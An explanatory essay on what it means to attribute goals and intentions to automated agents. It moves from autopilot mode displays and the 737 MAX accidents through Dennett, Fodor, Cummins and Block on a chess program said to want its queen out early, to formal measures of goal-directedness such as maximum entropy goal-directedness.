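# Attributing intentions to agents whose goals are not explicitly represented

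## What a display of a machine's goals normally shows

To attribute an intention to a system is to say what it intends to do, for example that an autopilot is trying to level off at 12,000 feet or that a robot vacuum is heading back to its charger. Engineers and users constantly talk this way, because anyone who supervises an automated system or works beside one needs some idea of what it will do next, and describing its intentions is a compact way to provide that. An operator display is any screen, sound or text that informs a supervisor or partner about what an automated agent is doing. Much of what appears on these displays attributes intentions to the agent in this sense.

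In conventional automation, the display shows an explicit goal, which the designers put in a separate, readable part of the system that the control process consults. This gives people a simple basis for attributing the goal to the machine. A trained neural network usually has no such part. It may drive a car or win at a video game without containing anything its engineers could label as its goal. People still attribute intentions to it, and often predict its behavior quite well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. It is harder to say whether such an attribution is true, and what evidence would settle the question, than it is for an autopilot.

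### A selected altitude

On a modern airliner, the pilot can select an altitude with a knob on the mode control panel. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) describes how the automation responds and what the pilot sees. The autopilot uses the selected altitude as its target and converts it into commands to the elevators and other control surfaces, while the autothrottle controls the engines. The pilot's main screen shows the target. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels across the top of that screen, shows which mode is controlling pitch, roll and thrust.

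All of this can be inspected. If the pilot dials in 12,000 feet, the automation stores that number and the screen displays it, and a technician who doubts the screen can compare the two. The stored number also determines where the aircraft levels off, so changing it to 14,000 would make the aircraft level off 2,000 feet higher.

American regulators require displays of this kind. The federal rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, obliges manufacturers to indicate the current mode, including any armed modes (modes waiting for some condition before they take over) and any transitions. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, presumably because a switch shows what the pilot asked for, which may differ from what the system is doing. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on compliance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), also calls for displaying the selected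 target values if the autopilot engages when on-screen steering guidance is not already running.

Pilots nevertheless find the automation puzzling. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, spent three years studying crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its day. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he found that they were generally enthusiastic but had mixed views about how automation affected their workload and errors. Three questions that people in the field still repeat come from his cockpit observations in that period: "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, credit him with a fourth, "how did I get here", and add that such questions still arise in cockpits today.

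A pilot with the target in plain view may still have to ask what the aircraft is doing, partly because targets can come from either the panel or the flight management system, a computer that holds the flight plan and can choose altitudes and speeds from it without further action by the crew. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude from the flight plan. The same research found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of changes on the mode annunciator, even though a green box appears briefly around each one.

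A pilot who knows the target and the mode may still be unable to predict the flight path. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), a NASA study counted 289 rules governing transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them. Similar-looking labels on the annunciator could correspond to very different trajectories.

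A display may also show a target that the automation is not working to reach. Sherry and Donnelly point out that the main flight display does not explicitly show whether the automation is controlling the aircraft to the targets. They describe an American Airlines flight that air traffic control had told to hold at 16,000 feet. During the turn into the holding pattern, the autothrottle disengaged by itself with the engines at idle, and the aircraft slowed well below its minimum safe speed before a vibrating control column alerted the crew.

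The 737 MAX accidents show a harder version of the problem, because the crews faced automation with its own goal. Normally a pilot can stop a runaway stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) by pulling the control column against its movement, which trips a cut-off switch. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) disables that switch while it is active, because it is designed to produce forward pressure on the column when the pilot pulls back. Pulling back therefore stops the stabiliser if the autopilot is driving the nose down, but not if MCAS is. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. Barshi and colleagues write that a system can be completely predictable to its designer and still look non-deterministic to the pilot.

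In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposes a better display, an add-on "interpreter" screen that uses simple graphics to show what the automatic flight system is doing and what it will do next. Mumaw says displays weren't improved earlier for economic reasons, because manufacturers want to keep pilots' type ratings common across models and to hold down certification risk and training costs. Engineers have the information for such a screen because they wrote the mode logic and can consult it, but a trained network has no equivalent written logic.

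### The demand for obvious intentions

Wiener's questions became a general requirement on automation. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked designers to build in two properties from the start, observability and directability. Users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) made observability the fifth challenge in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They wrote that an agent must make its targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious to the people and other agents who work with it.

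Even without a display, people can often work out what a human colleague is thinking by asking what they would be thinking themselves. Klein and colleagues warn that this shortcut usually fails with machines. They also note the irony that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, which applies with more force now than it did in 2004.

The paper's seventh challenge, on negotiation, assumes that an agent has goals it can convey. When circumstances change, team members have to revise what they are jointly trying to do, so an agent must be able to convey its current and potential goals. According to the paper, agents that cannot readily represent, reason about or modify their goals will interfere with coordination. The planning programs it was concerned with took in a set of goals and produced a plan, so there was always a goal to convey, even if the program was bad at discussing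 it. The paper treats an agent without a represented goal only as a poor teammate and gives no advice on what its display should show.

At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) made this demand more specific in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Their model sorts what an operator might need into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers its projections of consequences and chances of success, and the uncertainty in both. In slides on the model posted by the National Academies, the levels become questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, why, and what the operator should expect to happen, which is close to Wiener's list. An operator does not need all three levels, and someone short of time may do well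 enough with the proposed action and the projected outcome. A good display of an unreliable agent should make people trust it less, so the aim is not to raise trust.

Chen and colleagues based the model partly on the belief-desire-intention framework, a way of programming agents in which beliefs, desires and intentions are separate data structures. One of their worked examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot. Its goal-reasoning software represents the robot's location, its destination and the actions that lead there, and passes its results to a transparency module that feeds the operator's screen. The screen can show the goal because the software already represents it as a goal. A designer using the model could also display a goal that someone has inferred, but the model includes no method for inferring one.

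Later writers disagree about the level at which goals belong. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar three-level scheme but moves goals from level 1 to level 2, among the reasons for the agent's behaviour. The change matters little for an autopilot. It matters more for a trained network, because a goal listed beside fuel state and position looks like an instrument reading, whereas a goal offered as a reason looks like an explanation, which people know can be wrong.

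### Observation in, action out

A trained agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. (Klein and colleagues instead use "policy" to mean limits that people impose on an agent from outside.) The policy takes in an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or a set of sensor readings, and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. When the policy is a neural network, it computes this output through many layers of arithmetic, using constants, called weights, that were set in training. After the agent acts and the world changes, the network repeats the arithmetic on a new observation.

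In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training such agents, the weights start out more or less random and a training program scores what the agent does. The score is the reward. In the simplest version the program adjusts the weights after each action like this:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here θ is the weights, π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o, R is the total reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. A large positive R moves them further in that direction, and a negative R moves them the opposite way. After millions of such adjustments, the agent tends to do things that scored well.

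In this formula, the reward only scales the changes to the weights, and the network typically never receives it as an input. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so an engineer could delete the code that computes the reward without changing the network's actions. Nobody can simply read the reward back out of the weights either, because doubling every reward and halving the step size leaves each weight change the same. Two different reward functions can therefore produce identical networks.

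That example is harmless because the two rewards favour the same behaviour, but others are less so. Suppose an engineer trains a policy to fly at 2,000 feet above sea level, always over the sea, using a barometric altimeter, which indicates height above sea level, and a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the surface below. Over water the two agree, so training doesn't favour reliance on either one. If the aircraft then crossed a broad plateau 800 feet high, a policy that relied on the barometric altimeter would stay at 2,000 feet above sea level, one that relied on the radio altimeter would climb to 2,800, and one that averaged the two would settle at 2,400. All three could have earned identical rewards in training, but a display reading "target: 2,000 feet above sea level", copied from the training specification, would be correct only for the first.

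A trained network may still have a goal. Some designers include a target in the network's observations, where it can be read whether or not the network reliably acts on it. Other systems learn an estimate of future reward and use it while they run. A network may also develop internal activations that function as a goal or plan, though nobody designed them to, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it has. The reward describes what the trainers encouraged. It is evidence, sometimes good evidence, of what the agent will pursue, but it is not a stored target like an autopilot's.

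### What a display can claim, and on what evidence

On a display, "intention" can mean the machine's next action (the aircraft is about to pitch up), its plan (it will climb, turn at the next waypoint and then descend), or its goal (to be at 12,000 feet, or in Denver). Li and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they separate operational, tactical and strategic communication. Being right about one of these does not guarantee being right about another, because many goals could require a climb at this moment, and an operator who knows the destination may not know the route.

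Each kind of content in a display has four possible sources. A display can print a stored value, as the autopilot's does. If no such value is stored, a designer can infer the intention from behaviour by asking which goal would explain the agent's actions so far. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) treats these two approaches as complementary research traditions. Belief-desire-intention systems represent such attitudes explicitly, while goal recognition estimates them from what an observer can see. A researcher with access to the network can instead decode its activations, commonly with a probe, which is a small model trained to extract a specified piece of information from them. Finally, the agent can make its own statement, as when a game-playing agent announces its next subtask to a human partner or a language model writes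 out its reasoning before it acts.

Evidence about a machine's goals can mislead in several ways. A stored value misleads when the controller has stopped consulting it, as when an autothrottle is disengaged. Behaviour may fit several goals equally well. A probe may recover information that is present in the network but plays no part in choosing the action. The agent's own explanation may also be unreliable. Mirsky and colleagues warn that people may accept a fluent rationale that does not faithfully identify the basis of a recommendation, and that the reasoning language models write out can omit factors that influenced the answer.

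The standard account of how an intention differs from a wish or a leaning comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and the belief-desire-intention framework takes its third term from his work. Bratman treats an intention as an element of a plan and distinguishes it from a desire by commitment. Someone may want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to spend it finishing a report, and it is not irrational to have both competing desires. Once she intends to go to the cinema, the matter is settled unless something comes up. She stops reconsidering the alternatives every few minutes, works out means (which film, which bus), and rules out options that would clash with going. An intention therefore persists and constrains later choices, though she has reason to drop it if the cinema burns down.

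The selected altitude meets this standard only in a limited sense. It persists and constrains every pitch command until someone changes it, but the autopilot never considers whether to give it up. A policy without memory computes each action afresh from the current observation, so it may look committed simply because it is responding to the results of its earlier actions. For example, it may add a brick because it observes a half-built wall. A display that prints "intends" makes a stronger claim than one that prints "prefers". To show that an agent intends something rather than merely tends towards it, one would want to see it hold its course when a tempting alternative appears, and abandon that course when it no longer serves its purpose.

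An operator can ask what makes a displayed intention true and what it predicts in situations unlike those in which the agent was trained or observed. The autopilot's display is true because of a number in memory that the control process is using at that moment. It predicts that, with the right modes engaged, the aircraft will level off at that number over terrain it has never crossed. The policy trained over the sea has no such number, and until it reaches the plateau, the operator cannot tell from its record of level flight which height it will hold there.

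## A chess program said to want its queen out early

Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, reports that the designer of a chess-playing program criticized a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece, and bringing it out in the first few moves is usually a mistake because the opponent can gain time by attacking it with weaker pieces. The remark would therefore help anyone about to play the rival program, and the designer said that one could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the program's many levels of explicit representation meant "I should get my queen out early".

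The operator whose aircraft learned to fly over the sea is in the same position. But engineers wrote every line of the chess program, so anyone who doubts the remark can read the code.

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that reading the code isn't quite enough to find a program's goals, because a program can construct a goal while it is running. Suppose it has a rule that, in certain circumstances, constructs the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the machine will regularly have the goal of deploying its queen, though no programmer wrote that goal down. A display could then print it. Cummins sets this case aside as boring and assumes, as Dennett presumably did, that the machine never constructs such a goal.

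### Three ways to predict a move

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical constitution and the laws of physics. For the chess program, that would mean tracking the electrical state of every circuit in the computer. The prediction would be exact even if a memory chip was failing, but nobody could do the calculation.

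Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. People do this when they predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict the chess program's moves this way, a person needs the code and has to follow its search through a great many positions, which in practice means running a second copy. This also gives the exact move, unless the hardware fails. But it gives only one move at a time, so someone who wants to know how the program tends to play still has to run many games and find a way to describe them.

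A predictor can take the intentional stance without access to the code. The predictor treats the program as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor therefore assumes that the chess program knows where the pieces are and how they move, and that it wants to win and so to keep its rooks. The predictor then works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do. In Dennett's example, the program will not take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose its rook.

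Predicting the program's moves this way requires only some skill at chess. The method often fails to single out one move, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, and the program will very probably choose one of those.

The remark about the queen doesn't come directly from this procedure, because a chess player ought not to believe that the queen should come out early. That is bad chess. Dennett allows for false beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards, but a false belief needs a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it. Here the designer had no such explanation, only experience of how the program played. Still, attributing the belief supports more predictions than saying that the program usually moves its queen early, because a belief combines with other beliefs and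 desires. If a pawn blocks the queen, someone who takes the remark seriously will expect the program to move the pawn, which a tally of queen moves alone would give no reason to expect.

### Patterns that a physicist could miss

Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance, and that nothing more is required. In his view, the system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. So if the best interpretation of the rival program includes the belief about the queen, the program has that belief, whatever its code contains.

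Dennett argues that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works when they do is an objective matter, so beliefs don't depend only on the observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone. But they miss something real, because they don't see that countless other finger motions, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, someone who predicted every voltage in the chess computer might never notice that the same program on different hardware would get its queen into the same trouble.

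Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains this objectivity in terms of compression. A set of data contains a pattern if it can be described in less space than a list of every item would take, whether or not anybody has found the pattern. The description can have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter than the full list when it includes them. "Gets its queen out early, except in games 12 and 57" could therefore describe a real pattern in a hundred games. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on the intentional stance.

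In one of the paper's examples, Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Patterns in the grid can, in principle, form a working computer. Someone could predict the computer's next move with certainty by applying the rule to trillions of cells. An onlooker who recognised it as a chess player could instead look for a good move and predict that, which would take far less work but could turn out wrong.

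Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same agent may do about equally well, each with its own errors, and that there may then be no further fact about which is right. This matters to an operator because the two may disagree about what the agent will do next. For example, the rival accounts of the aircraft trained over the sea compress its record equally well, and Dennett could say which was worse only after the aircraft had reached the plateau.

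### Whether a thermostat believes anything

If predictability is enough for belief, many things seem to have beliefs. Dennett says that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. He even considers the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move.

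Dennett rules out the lectern because the intentional stance adds nothing to what everyone already knew about it, and anyone could tailor beliefs and desires to fit an object that never moves. He grants the thermostat perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but argues that nothing inside it is specifically about heat, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch. If engineers let it see people shivering, taught it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and had it buy its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs that the mechanism could do and make it more reasonable to say that its states concern the temperature of the room. Dennett thinks that people lie much further along the same scale, and that there is no point on it at which real belief begins.

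I think it is natural to object to the starting point, as Jonathan Bennett does in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* with what he calls the unity condition.

Animals seek food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers exactly those cases. Describing an animal as wanting food groups them together. A single mechanism already covers every case of a simple thermostat's behavior, so describing what the thermostat wants doesn't group anything further.

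If the rival program contained a line of code that made it move its queen early, that line would explain exactly the moves in question, and there would be little need to mention beliefs. Ascribing a belief is more useful when the moves have various causes that share nothing else. Under Bennett's condition, the absence of such a line therefore counts somewhat in favour of the designer's remark, even though it had made the remark look doubtful.

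### Fodor's demand for a representation

Dennett told the chess story in an essay on Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which argues that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the head. On this view, in Crane's (1990) summary in *The Language of Thought*, anyone who has a belief or a desire has a sentence with that content "written" in their head, and the claim is meant literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the central thesis in general form, which for belief comes to this:

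S believes that P if and only if S stands in the belief relation to a mental representation that means P.

Wanting is a different relation to the same kind of representation. The theory is attractive because it explains how the content of a thought can make things happen. A written symbol has a physical form as well as a meaning, and a machine can respond to the form in ways that fit the meaning, as a calculator does with numerals. In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, Radu Bogdan calls this semantic causation and doubts that all cognition works that way.

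In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor summed up the demand as "no intentional causation without explicit representation" and applied it to the chess program. He argued that whether the machine has to represent the rule about the queen depends on whether consulting the rule is a step in its operations. In Dennett's machine it apparently isn't, so the thought about the queen never occurs in the machine and causes none of its moves, and the case is no counterexample. The program does compute over the positions on the board, so it must represent those explicitly.

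Dennett had already argued that people believe far more than they could have stored as separate sentences in their heads. Readers of his essay believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though he guessed that the idea had never occurred to any of them, and it's hard to suppose that they had worked it out unconsciously in childhood. This counts against the theory that every belief needs its own stored sentence. But Fodor's narrower slogan concerns only contents that are causing something, and the belief about zebras was presumably causing nothing until Dennett brought it up.

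Dennett's example of a woman called Mary and two robots is a stronger challenge to Fodor's view. Engineers build one robot, Ruth, whose internal processes match Mary's, and another, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes its results differently. Dennett holds that Sally believes whatever Mary and Ruth believe, even if she is a poor model of Mary's psychology. Someone who shares Fodor's view can deny this if Sally lacks the relevant representations, but since the robots behave alike, they must then explain what the denial would help anyone predict.

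Dennett expects some loose version of the language of thought, a theory of inner representations, to prove correct, because he can't see how else a finite brain could do so much. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed. He separates two empirical claims: that people's behaviour has a pattern best described in terms of beliefs, and that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thinks the evidence for the second is weaker.

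### How the habit could arise

Cummins points out that neither side of this dispute explains how a chess program could come to move its queen early without representing that aim.

The behavior might come from the order in which the program considers moves. Suppose it looks at moves by its lesser pieces first and turns to the queen only if none of them scores high enough. Suppose also that its designers tuned the scoring for the middle of the game, when aggressive moves work well. In the opening, few moves count as aggressive, so moves by the lesser pieces keep scoring too low and the program keeps turning to the queen. It behaves as if only a queen move were good enough, though it doesn't represent getting the queen out early as a goal.

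The opponents may also be part of the cause. Cummins imagines a program with rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents frustrate these tactics in similar ways, until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. He remarks that bringing the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal.

Or the program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Even here Cummins denies that the machine shares the programmer's belief that the queen should come out early. He argues that executing a rule differs from representing one, and that a rubber band that stretches when pulled has no belief about stretching. To count as a belief, a representation must at least be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence.

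All these programs could produce the games that the designer complained about, but they would behave differently in unfamiliar ones. Against a weak opponent who never threatens the knights, nothing would make the program with poor tactics move its queen. The program with badly tuned scoring would probably still move it, but might stop if its designers lowered the score at which a move counts as good enough. The program with the explicit instruction would bring out its queen against any opponent. The designer's remark predicts play well against the sort of opponent he had in mind, but in other cases its accuracy depends on details of the program's mechanism that he didn't mention.

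Dennett could accept all this. By his criterion, the best interpretation is the most predictive one, and the program with poor tactics would be better interpreted as wanting to control the centre and protect its knights. But the games that prompted the remark would not be enough to show this. Someone would have to play the program against weak opponents or read its code.

### A machine that looks up its answers

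Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that behaviour alone can never be enough to make a system intelligent. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by typing. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. Block suggests that the programmers might give the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation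 that matches the whole exchange so far and again types the next line. The machine could reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

Block uses a story about chess to answer the charge that he is simply redefining intelligence. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, and plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Everyone who learns this stops regarding the games as evidence of his brilliance, which suggests that the ordinary idea of intelligence already depends on how a performance is produced. Block also doesn't require other minds to work like human ones. He would count Martians with quite different internal processing as intelligent, and his argument requires only that one kind of processing doesn't qualify.

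A lookup-table version of the rival chess program would store the original's reply to every sequence of moves an opponent could make, so it would bring its queen out just as early. By Dennett's criterion, it would seem to share the original's belief about the queen, since ascribing that belief would predict its moves equally well. Block's reasoning suggests instead that the table only records the original's play.

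*True Believers* offers a reply to this sort of case, though it doesn't discuss Block. Small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply the complexity it needs, so a real system with rich and reliable behaviour has to use some compact, general method. For example, if a chess opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a table covering 40 turns needs about 10⁵⁹ entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build such a table, so successful prediction is good practical evidence that the system uses something better. Block's point still holds as a claim about what intelligence is, because he only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

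However, the practical reply is much weaker for the opening, which is the part of the game the designer's remark concerned. Many chess programs can rely there on an opening book, a stored list of moves for familiar positions, and a program might bring its queen out early simply because its book contains a bad line. If an opponent played something unusual on the second move, the program would have no stored reply, and the habit might vanish.

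Block's argument gives an operator a reason to look inside a trained network, but little guidance on what to look for. He says his machine lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, and admits he can't say much about what that richness is. Researchers now use probes to look for inner representations, which comes closer to testing for what Fodor demanded.

### What language models are said to want

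The dispute has revived over language models, which produce fluent text about their own aims by rules their makers did not write. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the suggestion that these models are like printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They partly defend this suggestion, arguing that even new text may inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They find it harder to explain cases in which a model coins a new name for a new thing, since no earlier writer used that name to refer to it. An obvious explanation would be that the model intends to refer to it.

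Interpretationists can give that explanation. They hold, roughly as Dennett does, that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and that having them need not involve consciousness. Saying that a model intends something would then be a more modest claim than it sounds. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the models' words would need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that the models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kinds.

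In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against both traditions, asking whether they have inner representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Drawing on research into the models' internal workings, they argue that the models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. In an earlier version of the paper, they found the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. The chess program, by contrast, plainly had the disposition but lacked the representation. A language model may represent a great deal about chess, including that some players bring their queens out early, without being reliably disposed to act on what it represents.

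### What to print on the screen

Suppose the chess program had an operator display, and someone proposed that it should read "wants its queen out early". Dennett could accept this as a fact about the program if it belonged to the best available interpretation and kept predicting the play. He would have to withdraw it if games against weaker opponents supported a better interpretation. Fodor would allow the display to show the board position that the program is computing over, because the program represents that position and uses it in its computation. He would allow the line about the queen only as a summary of how the program plays, and Cummins would add that the summary may describe its opponents as much as the program. Someone persuaded by Block would find out whether the moves come from a search or from a list before displaying anything about what the program thinks.

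None of them has grounds for printing "intends", because the designer's remark is not evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense. "Tends to bring its queen out early against strong opponents" is a weaker claim than one using any of the mental verbs, and the operator can also see from it which opponents the record covers.

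## Measuring how well a goal predicts a mouse in a maze

Dennett ascribes a goal to a system because doing so helps people predict it. He gave no way to calculate how much it helps, so two people who disagree about the chess program can only compare their impressions of its games. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to calculate this. The measure uses only a system's actions and their effects, so it works for a trained network with no explicit goal.

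The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small maze. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, most people would say that it is trying to get the cheese. It is less clear what to say about a mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five.

### From a utility function to a score

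The calculation starts with a guess about what the mouse wants, written as a utility function, which scores outcomes. Here the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave. There is no single answer, because a mouse can want cheese and still be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a family of policies, one for each level of average utility that a mouse could attain in the maze. Many policies may attain the same average, and from these they take the most random one (the one with maximum entropy), so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. When there is only one move to make, every policy in the family has this form:

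π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

Here s is the position of the cheese, d is the mouse's move, U is the utility that results, and the sum runs over all the available moves. The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the policy amounts to tossing a coin. At β = log 2 it goes to the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, and as β grows it approaches certainty. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

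The last step is to see how well these policies predict the real mouse. Each policy gives some probability to the move that the mouse makes, and the logarithm of that probability is its mark for that move. Uniform guessing always gives probability ½ and so always gets log ½, or −0.693. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the average margin by which the best policy in the family beats uniform guessing:

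MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

In this formula, n is the number of available moves and E is an average over what the mouse actually does. If the mouse makes several decisions, the total is the sum of the margins. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy with β = log 2 gets an average mark of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.500, which beats uniform guessing by 0.193. A policy that expects the mouse to reach the cheese 90 per cent of the time has a margin of only 0.148, because it loses so much whenever the mouse goes the wrong way. A policy that is certain of success gets a mark of minus infinity the first time the mouse fails. The mouse's score is therefore 0.193. The same arithmetic gives these results for other mice:

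| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Average mark | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 50%, at random | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.693 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| Never | −∞ | 0 | 0.693 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how strongly the behaviour supports a goal-directed policy over a random one. After twenty runs, the 80 per cent mouse's record would typically be about 47 times as probable under the policy with β = log 2 as under coin-tossing. The record of the mouse that never fails would be about a million times as probable under the policy that always goes to the cheese as under coin-tossing.

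Predictable behaviour is not enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns left reaches the cheese only on the half of the runs when the cheese is on the left. No policy in the cheese-seeking family predicts its turns better than a coin toss, so it scores 0 for cheese.

### What the score depends on

The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If the cheese were worth 10 and its absence 0, the best β would shrink to compensate and the score would stay the same. This wouldn't be true if we put the utility function into the standard formula from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out rewards from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues show that, under that formula, the mouse that always gets the cheese would look more goal-directed towards twice the utility than towards the original, which makes no sense.

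The score doesn't depend on the sign of the utility either, as the bottom rows of the table show. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither record looks like chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than random. This would help an operator who needs to know whether an aircraft is seeking a mountain or avoiding it.

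The score also does not depend on how the mouse works inside, so Block's machine that looks up its answers would get the same score as any other system with the same behaviour. But the maximum score is log n for each decision, so a long maze with many turnings allows far higher scores than a short one, and scores from different mazes are not directly comparable.

If researchers don't know what the system might want, they can choose a class of utility functions, calculate the score for each, and keep the highest. For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, they need to try only three cases: it prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it doesn't care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the true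 score.

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of the optimal policy for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because a bigger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. But when they left the utility function open, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour better. A display that read "heading for the goal area" would have been true but less informative than one that named the squares.

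### Agents and devices

It is fairly easy to predict better than a coin toss, and a system can do something quite orderly without any goal being needed to explain it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a stiffer test, in which an explanation in terms of goals has to compete with a mechanical one. They call a system a "device" when they describe it directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" when they describe it by the function it optimises. They give the two descriptions equal probability at the outset, and then apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

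P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device description is a table that specifies the triangle's next move for each combination of its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables. Under the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. To get the two probabilities in the formula, Orseau and colleagues average over all the tables for the device description, and over all the balloons and error rates for the agent description.

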